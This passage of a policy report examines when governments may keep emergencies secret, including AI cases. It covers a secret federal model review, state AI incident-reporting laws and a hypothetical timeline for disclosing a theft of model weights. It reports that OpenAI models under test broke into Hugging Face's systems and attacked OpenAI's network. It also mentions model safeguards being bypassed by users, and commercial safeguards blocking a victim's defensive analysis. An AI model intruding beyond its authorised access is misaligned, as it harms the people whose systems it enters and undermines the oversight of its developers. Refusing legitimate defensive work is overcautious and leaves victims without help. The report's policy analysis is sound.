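| 2. Some people told of public opposition | −0.58 | −0.27 | +1.21 |
| 3. Secrecy brings no advantage | −0.89 | −0.50 | +1.19 |

In the first experiment, a secret success scored about one point higher than an open failure. Asking people twice might have exaggerated the importance of the outcome, so Myrick asked a fourth sample only once, at the end. Secrecy mattered even less in that sample. Secrecy did no clear extra damage when the public opposed the policy. It did more damage when it was pointless, although that comparison is between different groups of people.

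Other evidence is less comforting for officials. *Estimating the causal effect of transparency on policy evaluations* describes an experiment in Germany about a proposed trade agreement between the European Union and the United States. Secret negotiations lowered people's opinion of the agreement whatever it contained. Perhaps people judge secrecy more harshly in a deal that affects their own shopping than in a distant war. If so, they might also judge it harshly in an order to switch off an AI model they use at work.

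People may not be good at judging how open a government is. *Transparency actually* (de Fine Licht, 2013) reports an experiment with 1,099 participants. Those who believed a political decision had been made openly thought the process fairer and were more willing to accept the result, but actual openness had no direct effect on acceptance. Participants judged openness largely by cues, such as what outside sources said about it. A government could therefore win acceptance by finding a respected person to vouch for its openness, whether or not it had been open.

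An honest explanation afterwards may also win back some support. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) tested reactions to decisions about schools and found that decision-makers could gain a good deal of legitimacy by carefully explaining a choice they had made behind closed doors. Letting people watch the whole process produced more legitimacy only when the discussion was close to an ideal of respectful, rational argument.

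None of these experiments can show how people would react in a real emergency. Myrick's respondents had lost nothing, and a reliable narrator told them whether the operation had worked. In practice, the government that kept the secret may be the main source on whether its response worked. Officials also need the public's cooperation before anyone knows the outcome, and in all three experiments secrecy reduced approval most when the outcome was unknown. Approval of one operation is also weak evidence that people will believe the next warning.

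A secret operation can be illegitimate even if people approve of it after it succeeds, because they had no say in whether to take the risk.

### What each disclosure did in July 2026

Secrecy can also stop people from protecting themselves. Kaseya's customers rebuilt their systems while the FBI held the decryption key, and families from Namie fled in the same direction as the fallout. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, by contrast, both companies involved went public within days.

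OpenAI models undergoing an internal test broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and announced it on July 16, before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that the models were its own.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords, and to check their accounts for unusual activity. The company had also informed the police, but the police couldn't have replaced everyone's tokens. Hugging Face had already removed the intruder and closed the way in, so it had little reason to worry that the disclosure would tip anyone off.

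The announcement also helped other companies prepare. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers, and advised others to have one ready. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a program that gives trusted defenders better access to its models.

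OpenAI also heard the news but didn't at first realize it was involved. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer to ask whether its data was affected. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate strange activity on its network. On July 20, its investigators found evidence pointing to Hugging Face and got in touch again. Hugging Face replied that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation.

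OpenAI might have made the connection without the public announcement, because its own evidence also led to Hugging Face. The private exchange was more important. If Hugging Face had already found the server name by July 17 and mentioned it, the two companies might have made the connection three days earlier. OpenAI's agents were still attacking OpenAI's own network on July 19.

Once OpenAI acknowledged its role, outsiders knew whom to question. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 24, AI executives were demanding more details and OpenAI had promised a technical report. The company then brought in METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, to assess its models' behavior and publish their own findings. Both reports came out on August 26.

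OpenAI might have commissioned an outside review without this pressure, but the public would have had no reason to ask for the results. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, took the incident as proof that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. Delangue has an interest in that conclusion because his business depends on people sharing models, but the events of that July support it.

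Both companies could get these benefits without publishing everything at once. OpenAI privately told a software maker about a flaw in its product and helped test the fixes before publishing its full report.

Some useful information didn't reach the right people even inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one team noticed warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant those signs were. The tests resumed on July 7, four days before the break-in began. OpenAI admits that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

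Nobody seems to have hidden the signs on purpose, but deliberate secrecy can leave the same gap. An agency that tells only thirty people about an emergency may exclude someone who has seen the problem before. The thirty are unlikely to notice the omission, because they don't know what that person would have told them.

### Secret rules for new models

When only officials know the facts, they can also widen an emergency, favor a company or hide a mistake. The US government's review of unreleased AI models would let them do all three, although nobody has published evidence that officials have used it to favor a company.

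President Trump created the review with Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Developers can choose to let the government test a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The tests used to decide which models qualify are classified, and the NSA director makes the final decision. The order says it does not authorize any licensing requirement.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* explains that officials had learned users could get around the models' safeguards. The ban covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company withdrew both models from everyone. The department let selected partners use them again on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable, the public version, on June 30.

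On June 26, OpenAI also limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch in July.

The administration showed its finished rules for the review to a group of companies on August 4. It did not plan to publish them, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and the order doesn't require it to. The rules were still unpublished on October 13, as Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). In December, VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and he compared the NSA's work to "a secret regulatory regime." He did not name the models or say whether officials had acted under these rules.

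### The case against the secrecy, and for it

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the program is voluntary in name only. After what happened to Anthropic, a company has good reason to agree to whatever officials request. The rules also give some "trusted partners" early access to new models, but the public doesn't know who they are. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. Officials could also block one company's model and approve one from a rival in which the President's family had invested.

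These examples are hypothetical, and the Center is a political opponent of the administration. But people on the right have made similar complaints. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June 2 order created a system of compulsory approval, though it was presented as voluntary testing, and that the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models later that month confirmed this. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026).

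A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials explained the rules, and that key terms such as "state-of-the-art" had no clear definition. The rules reportedly leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. This might help the companies that make these models by sparing them a review, or hurt them if customers prefer models that the government has approved. Companies that can't read the rules will struggle to judge which is more likely.

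A court could in principle stop an abuse, but only if somebody sues. Just Security argues that the President could not lawfully require permits unless a statute authorized it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. However, a company that has privately agreed to a delay may not want to fight a government that will review its next model too, and a competitor that doesn't know about the agreement can't challenge it.

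The America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's policy, makes a good case for reviewing models early. It estimates that in early 2026 the models leading companies used internally were about two months ahead of those the public knew about. A foreign government that stole one could launch cyberattacks with better tools than American defenders had. The NSA also has an advantage as the reviewer because, according to VandeHei, no other federal agency has the skills and staff to test the best models.

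That is an argument for the review, but not for hiding its rules. A Semafor columnist comes closer to defending the secrecy. He thinks the real purpose is to give the government a head start on new cyber offense and defense abilities, which it would naturally want to keep private. But he also points out that nobody approves drugs or tests cars by secret methods, and he suspects that the government doesn't have much to hide yet. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports another defense, that the document is still changing.

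Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but "no good reason to hide how the program works." This seems right, because a company that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which abilities the NSA fears most. Neither could do much with a description of who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can appeal. If the rules are still changing, the government can put a date on each version.

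Public decisions are also easier to correct. Because the export controls on Anthropic's models were public, anyone could see that they had cut off the trusted partners as well as foreign users. The government restored those partners' access after two weeks, though it said the reason was progress on safeguards. If the NSA reviews models privately, hospitals can't object when it rejects one that would have helped them find flaws in their software, and nobody outside can ask what its testers missed when it approves a dangerous one.

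### Is a standing review still an emergency measure?

The export controls of June 12 were arguably an emergency measure. Officials had found a particular problem that they considered urgent, and they lifted the controls on the public model 18 days later. The review is ordinary regulation, even though its tests may reveal an AI emergency. It applies to future models whether or not anyone has found a problem with them, and it has no publicly known end date.

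It may also be growing. Mitchell reports that in August officials told companies they might add open-weight models. Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models, but would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The America First Policy Institute wants the government to see models that companies never intend to release.

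Each step might be sensible, since a model can be dangerous before its release and can be stolen whether or not the company planned to sell it. But Mokrosinska's worry that thresholds fall with each new threat applies here too, and outsiders can't tell how far this one has fallen without seeing the rules.

RANE (2026) reports that when OpenAI limited its launch in June, it said this kind of government access should not become the "long-term default." Defenders of the review could reply that every new model may bring a new danger, so the government can't wait for an emergency to start testing. That is a good reason to make the review permanent. But a permanent program leaves time for hearings, a statute and published rules, and a government may not have that time when a thief is copying a model. The program could publish its rules and still keep some methods secret, just as the tax code is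 public even though tax authorities don't reveal how they choose whom to audit.

Even the Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has co-sponsored a bill that would give oversight to civilians instead of the national security agencies. As a compromise, the NSA could run the secret tests while a civilian agency publishes the rules and hears appeals.

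### Secrets about systems that are hard to understand

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the law professor Ashley Deeks describes two black boxes, one inside the other. National security agencies work in secret, and they increasingly use AI systems whose decisions are hard to explain. Someone who gets past the official secrecy may still be unable to find out why an AI system did what it did.

Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, summarizes how this weakens the usual checks. A government lawyer deciding whether an operation is legal may be unable to trace the data used to train the system, especially if a contractor built it. Legislators may not know whether an AI tool helped write an intelligence report or contributed to a strike that killed civilians, so they might not know which failures to investigate.

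Deeks writes mainly about the government's own use of AI, but much of the argument applies to its review of other people's models. The NSA might reject a model because it behaved dangerously in a test, without knowing whether the cause was the model or the way the agency set up the test. Outsiders could help find out, but only if they knew about the test. After the July incident, OpenAI had full access to its own models and records, and help from outside experts. It still took five weeks to publish a full account, and even then called its understanding of the causes "evolving." A few officials working alone for 30 days would probably do worse.

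Secrecy does more harm when nobody fully understands the system. If engineers know exactly how a machine works, a small group may be able to check it well. When they don't, people with different methods are more likely to notice something that group missed.

Deeks proposes a law requiring agencies to report high-risk uses of AI to Congress, much as they report covert action. She also wants an expert board with access to classified information, and "radical transparency" from the executive about how it intends to use these systems. Patel supports much of this but doubts that agencies will volunteer more than vague statements. She also points out that reporting rules for covert action assume separate, identifiable operations, whereas an AI system that advises commanders may run all day. This is less of a problem for the model review, because officials could report each rejection as a separate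 decision.

Patel also has some evidence that agencies could disclose more than they do. Congress has required the government to review important opinions of the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance and consider releasing them. Agencies blacked out parts of the published versions, but the public still learned how some surveillance programs worked and whether officials had followed the court's orders. When the NSA rejects a model, it could similarly publish the date, the general kind of danger and whether the company agreed, while keeping the test itself secret.

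## How long may each kind of secret last?

A rule can end a secret on a fixed date, such as 30 days after the government detects a theft, or when a specific event happens, such as a repair or an arrest. Dates and events fail in different ways, so some rules use both and end the secret at whichever comes first.

### Dates and events

A fixed time limit is easy to check, because a judge who knows when an agency detected a theft can count 30 days without knowing anything about AI. But lawmakers have to choose the number before they know the case. If police plan to raid the thief's server on day 33, disclosure on day 30 warns him three days before the raid. If they arrest him and seize the only copy on day 4, the agency can still keep the theft secret for another 26 days for no reason.

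Tying the end of secrecy to an event fits the individual case better, because the secrecy lasts only as long as it is needed. But some events never happen, and others are hard to recognize. An agency that promises to stay silent "until we have contained the stolen model" might stay silent forever, since nobody can prove that the thief has no other copy. The agency also usually decides whether the event has happened, and it may be slow to acknowledge it. An arrest is much easier to verify, but some suspects never travel to a country that would arrest them.

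Suppose that investigators finish their work within 60 days in four thefts out of five, with each day equally likely, and never finish in the rest. The table compares five rules for ending the secret.

| The secret ends | Chance that investigators finish in time | Average length of the silence |
|---|---|---|
| On day 30 | 40% | 30 days |
| On day 60 | 80% | 60 days |
| When investigators finish | 80% | About 30 days in four cases, forever in the fifth |
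| When they finish or on day 30, whichever comes first | 40% | 24 days |
| When they finish or on day 60, whichever comes first | 80% | 36 days |

The combined rules give investigators the same chance as a fixed date with the same limit, and the public waits less. But lawmakers still have to choose the limit. Moving it from 30 to 60 days doubles the investigators' chance and adds about 12 days of silence on average. Whether that is worth it depends on what the thief can do to other people in that time. And if the agency doesn't admit that it has finished, a combined rule works no better than a fixed date.

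### Six days in October 1962

On October 16, 1962, President Kennedy learned that a U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He kept this from the public for six days, until October 22, while he and a small group of advisers argued about whether to bomb the sites, invade Cuba or blockade it. The Soviet government didn't know he had found the missiles, and Kennedy did not mention the photographs when the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, visited the White House on October 18. If the Soviets had known, they could have hurried to finish the sites or made their own announcement first.

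Kennedy told the public once he had chosen a blockade and the armed forces were nearly ready to begin it, not on a date fixed in advance. This worked partly because he could not run a blockade in secret, since ships' captains have to know that the navy will stop them. But if a government privately asks an AI company to pause its research, the pause can go on for years without anyone announcing it.

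Kennedy might not have been able to keep the secret for another week. By that Sunday, reporters in Washington had worked out much of the story, and he had to ask newspapers to hold it. People outside the executive branch also had little say in the timing. He briefed congressional leaders about two hours before his speech, too late for them to change the plan, although some thought a blockade was too weak.

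The crisis also produced a secret with no end date or release trigger. On October 27, the president's brother Robert privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its own missiles from Turkey. The missiles were gone by the following spring, but the president's former advisers did not publicly confirm the assurance until 1982. The secrecy spared the president an argument with allies and voters that would have been inconvenient at any time.

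### How the US securities rule works

The United States has a combined rule for cyberattacks on companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), most of which have publicly traded shares. The Department of Justice (2023) quotes the rule in its guidelines on delaying disclosure.

1. The company decides whether the attack is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important.
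2. If it is, the company has four business days to publish the nature, scope, timing and likely effects of the attack. It can leave out technical details that would get in the way of its response.
3. A company that thinks publication would be dangerous contacts the FBI, ideally before it has finished deciding whether the attack is material. A government agency can also ask for a delay if the company agrees to one. The FBI assesses the request and passes it to the Justice Department.
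4. The Attorney General can allow a delay of up to 30 days from the date when disclosure was due, if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.
5. The Attorney General can allow up to 30 more days on the same grounds. Whoever wants the extension should ask at least five business days before the first delay ends.
6. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can allow a last delay of up to 60 days, but only for national security.
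7. After those 120 days, the SEC itself decides whether to allow any more time, and it considers this only if the Attorney General indicates that more is necessary.

A company that has asked for a delay and is still waiting for an answer on the fourth business day has to publish, as the law firm Skadden (2023) explains. This puts pressure on officials to decide quickly.

Under the guidelines, even a very damaging attack qualifies for a delay only if disclosing it would make things worse. The department expects disclosure to be dangerous less often than the attacks themselves. Its examples of dangerous disclosures involve a flaw that nobody can yet repair, a confidential source who might be revealed, and a planned operation to arrest the attackers or seize their servers. The Attorney General can also delay the disclosure of only some facts, for instance by letting the company publish when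 the attack happened but not how.

A delay can also end before its fixed limit. If the agency that recommended it decides that publication is no longer dangerous, the agency must immediately notify the Justice Department, which can then end the delay. The weakness is that this depends on the judgment of the agency that wanted the secrecy. For the first 120 days, nobody outside the executive branch has to approve the delay, and the department describes its authority over these decisions as "sole" and "discretionary."

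### AT&T's 84 days

AT&T learned on April 19, 2024 that a hacker claimed to have copied its call logs (Friedman, 2024, *AT&T discloses information to SEC on cyber incident*). The theft affected nearly all of the company's customers. The logs didn't include customers' names, but free online tools can often match a phone number to its owner's name.

AT&T disclosed the theft in a filing on July 12, 84 days after hearing about it. According to the filing, which Board Cybersecurity (2024) reproduces, the Justice Department approved delays on May 9 and June 5. The first 20 days passed before the department approved any delay, because the SEC's deadline runs from when a company decides that an attack is material, not from when it detects the attack.

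July 12 is exactly 60 days after May 13, so AT&T's disclosure may originally have been due on May 13, and the company may have used both 30-day delays in full. If so, the early ending had no effect in this case. Perhaps publication was dangerous for the full 60 days, but it's also possible that nobody was in a hurry to announce bad news before the limit.

The filing mentions efforts to arrest those involved, one of the grounds in the guidelines, but doesn't explain why the department approved the delays. Senator Charles Grassley wrote to AT&T to ask why it had waited nearly three months, and also wrote to the Justice Department about the breach.

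The Justice Department does not seem to publish a count of the delays it has granted, so it is hard to tell whether AT&T's case was typical. AT&T's delays became public because the company mentioned them in its filing. Congress gets yearly totals of delayed-notice search warrants, and it could ask for yearly totals of these delays without learning about any attack that is still secret.

### AI incident reports in California and New York

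Two state laws set deadlines for AI companies to tell the government about a "critical safety incident." The deadlines and confidentiality rules below are from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), part of the state's RAISE Act.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
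| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after the company discovers the incident | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Deadline if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who else may receive them | The Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | Other government bodies |
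| Can the public request the reports? | No | No |
| Yearly summary | From 2027, to the Legislature and the governor | From 2028, to the governor and eight legislative leaders |

Urgent reports go to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police.

New York's ordinary deadline is much shorter and also harder to postpone. Under the SEC rule, a company might gain time by putting off a formal decision, but it can't do that in New York once it has good reason to believe an incident happened. Like the SEC deadline, the seven-day deadline for telling Congress about the FBI breach described earlier depended on when officials reached a conclusion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

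Neither state requires its officials to pass individual reports to legislators. California officials may do so after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security. CalMatters (2025) reports that the copies legislators receive may leave out whatever companies describe as trade secrets.

The public gets even less information. California's yearly summary must be anonymous and combine information from many incidents, and officials must leave out anything that would compromise a company's security or trade secrets. The first summary is due on January 1, 2027, and the public will probably be able to read it, because California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* has a column for a link to it. New York's summary has similar limits. Neither state sets a release date for the individual reports, so a report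 could still be secret years after the incident ended.

California lawmakers explained that publishing the reports might threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. That risk justifies keeping a report secret during the response, but not for ten years.

Members of the public can also submit reports through a confidential portal that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to. If a company stays silent, an outsider who notices the incident could still report it.

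The laws have a larger gap for stolen weights. California's SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* both count a theft as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury." A theft could also lead to a reportable incident in other ways, for example if the stolen model caused more than $1 billion of damage by carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. But if someone stole the weights of an AI company's best model and nobody had yet come to harm, the company would not have to report the theft to either state. California's whistleblower protections use a wider definition that includes thefts causing property damage, but this does not widen the company's duty to report.

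State officials and researchers have noticed that reporting is too limited. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California announces recommendations that include wider incident reporting and a power for the state to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. If lawmakers adopt that power, they will also have to decide how soon the state must disclose its use. Customers of a popular model would notice a shutdown within minutes, but they might not know who ordered it.

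### Emergencies that a government has to announce

Sometimes the law does not let a government keep the emergency itself secret, even briefly. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that the United States and most other countries have joined, lets a state suspend some of the treaty's rights during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Lawyers call this a derogation. The state must first officially proclaim the emergency, and under Article 4(3) it must "immediately inform" the other member states, through the UN Secretary-General, of which provisions it has suspended and why. It must notify them again on the date it ends the suspension.

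So a government can't properly suspend these rights and keep the suspension a deep secret. If it responded to an AI-run attack by imposing a curfew that went beyond the treaty's ordinary limits, it would have to announce the emergency and give its reasons, but it could still hide how it was tracking the attackers. Most of the actions in this report, such as blocking a model or tracing a thief, would probably not require a derogation, in which case Article 4(3) would not apply.

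The National Emergencies Act of 1976 has a similar requirement for American presidents who want to use powers that other statutes reserve for a national emergency. The president must send the emergency proclamation to Congress immediately, publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and specify which statutes the government will use. Later orders can go to Congress in confidence where appropriate, so some details can stay secret even though the legal basis is public from the start.

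The emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. This limit is weak in practice, because renewal takes little more than a signature. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. An old emergency can also make a new announcement unnecessary. President Obama declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity in 2015, and a government that used it to freeze the assets of someone who stole an AI model might not need to declare a new one about AI. The public would know that the power existed, but not that officials were using it because of a stolen model.

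### A weight theft from day 0 to day 365

The timetable below applies these rules to a hypothetical theft. Its periods are inferences from the rules compared here and are not law. Officials have two days to write down a covert action finding after the President makes an urgent decision. Google Project Zero sets a seven-day deadline for a flaw that attackers are already using. A delayed-notice warrant can usually postpone notice for up to 30 days. The first delay under the SEC rule is also limited to 30 days, and the rule's three delays add up to 120 days. A national emergency lasts a year unless it is renewed.

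| Stage | What officials could hide | From whom | Reason | Who must approve an extension | What ends it, whichever comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, from day 0 | The theft and the response | The thief and the public | The thief could hurry or switch routes | A judge | Engineers cut the connection, the thief finishes, or day 2 arrives |
| Tracing, until day 7 | That anyone has noticed the theft | The thief and the public | Police may still be able to seize the only copy | A judge, for up to a week at a time and never past day 30 | Police seize the copy, investigators find signs of another copy or of an attack, or day 7 arrives |
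| Repair and arrest, until day 120 | The flaw the thief used, and the suspect's name | The suspect, other attackers and the public | Others could use the flaw, and the suspect could flee | A judge, for up to 60 days at a time | For the flaw, 30 days after a repair; for the name, an arrest; for both, day 120 |
| Review, until day 365 | Informants and tracing methods | Foreign spies, criminals and the public | They could avoid the same methods next time | A reviewer outside the agency, once a year | The method becomes public or obsolete, or day 365 arrives |

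None of the stages allows officials to hide the theft from everyone outside the executive branch. The agency would tell a judge and the eight congressional leaders by day 2, and the full intelligence committees by day 7. It would give the judge a dated record of when it detected the theft, and warn other AI companies in confidence once the connection was cut. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have a voluntary agreement to share information about unauthorized access to their models, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that it is unclear how this works in practice.

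Suppose the stolen model is very good at finding flaws in software. On day 0, the company's engineers notice that someone is copying its weights, and they call the FBI. The engineers need a day to find every route out of the network. On day 1 they cut the connection, but the thief finished copying the weights an hour earlier, so the secrecy of the first stage no longer serves a purpose.

On day 4 investigators find the copy on a rented server abroad, and the local police can raid it on day 9. Without an extension, the government would have to announce the theft on day 7 and probably lose the server. A judge reviews the plan and allows one more week. The police raid the server on day 9, but its records show that the thief sent a second copy elsewhere on day 6. Although the extension runs to day 14, the government announces the theft on day 9 because the copy on the server is no longer the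 only one. It tells hospitals and other likely targets what kinds of attack the model can carry out.

It doesn't yet name the suspect or describe the flaw that let him in. Engineers repair the flaw on day 40, so its details come out on day 70. The suspect stays in a country that won't arrest him. On day 120 prosecutors ask for more time to keep the charge secret, and the judge gives them 60 days because the suspect has booked a flight to a country that might arrest him. If he cancels the flight, prosecutors should publish the charge, since waiting would help only if he had other plans to travel.

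By day 365 the government publishes an account of the theft. It includes the dates, the legal basis, each extension and the fact that a copy is still missing. With the reviewer's approval, the government leaves out the name of an informant who helped find the server.

The seven-day limit is probably the easiest entry to dispute. Investigators who need help from several countries may not have found the server by then, and under the SEC rule the Attorney General could allow an initial delay of 30 days. A hospital might complain that seven days is far too long if the stolen model can break into its network. The right limit depends on the model, so lawmakers might prefer a shorter one for a model that criminals could use immediately.

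The absolute 30-day limit for hiding the theft is also debatable. It would force an announcement on day 30 even if a raid were planned for day 33, while the SEC rule could allow another three months of silence or more. The argument for the limit is that a month gives a thief plenty of time to copy the file. But that argument would be much weaker if investigators had watched the server continuously since the theft and knew that nothing had left it.

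Others would object to having a judge decide, because the Attorney General can consult the intelligence agencies and may understand the danger better. The SEC rule leaves the first 120 days of delay to the Attorney General. But judges already decide whether police may delay notice of a search, and they can do so in secret.

Intelligence agencies would probably object most to the last row. They often protect sources and methods for decades, and an informant may be in as much danger after ten years as after one. A yearly review can allow for that by renewing the secrecy of the informant's name. But the reviewer may start to renew everything, as presidents have done with the emergency over Iran. The Federal Reserve avoids this problem by automatically publishing the names of banks that borrow from its discount window about two years after they borrow.
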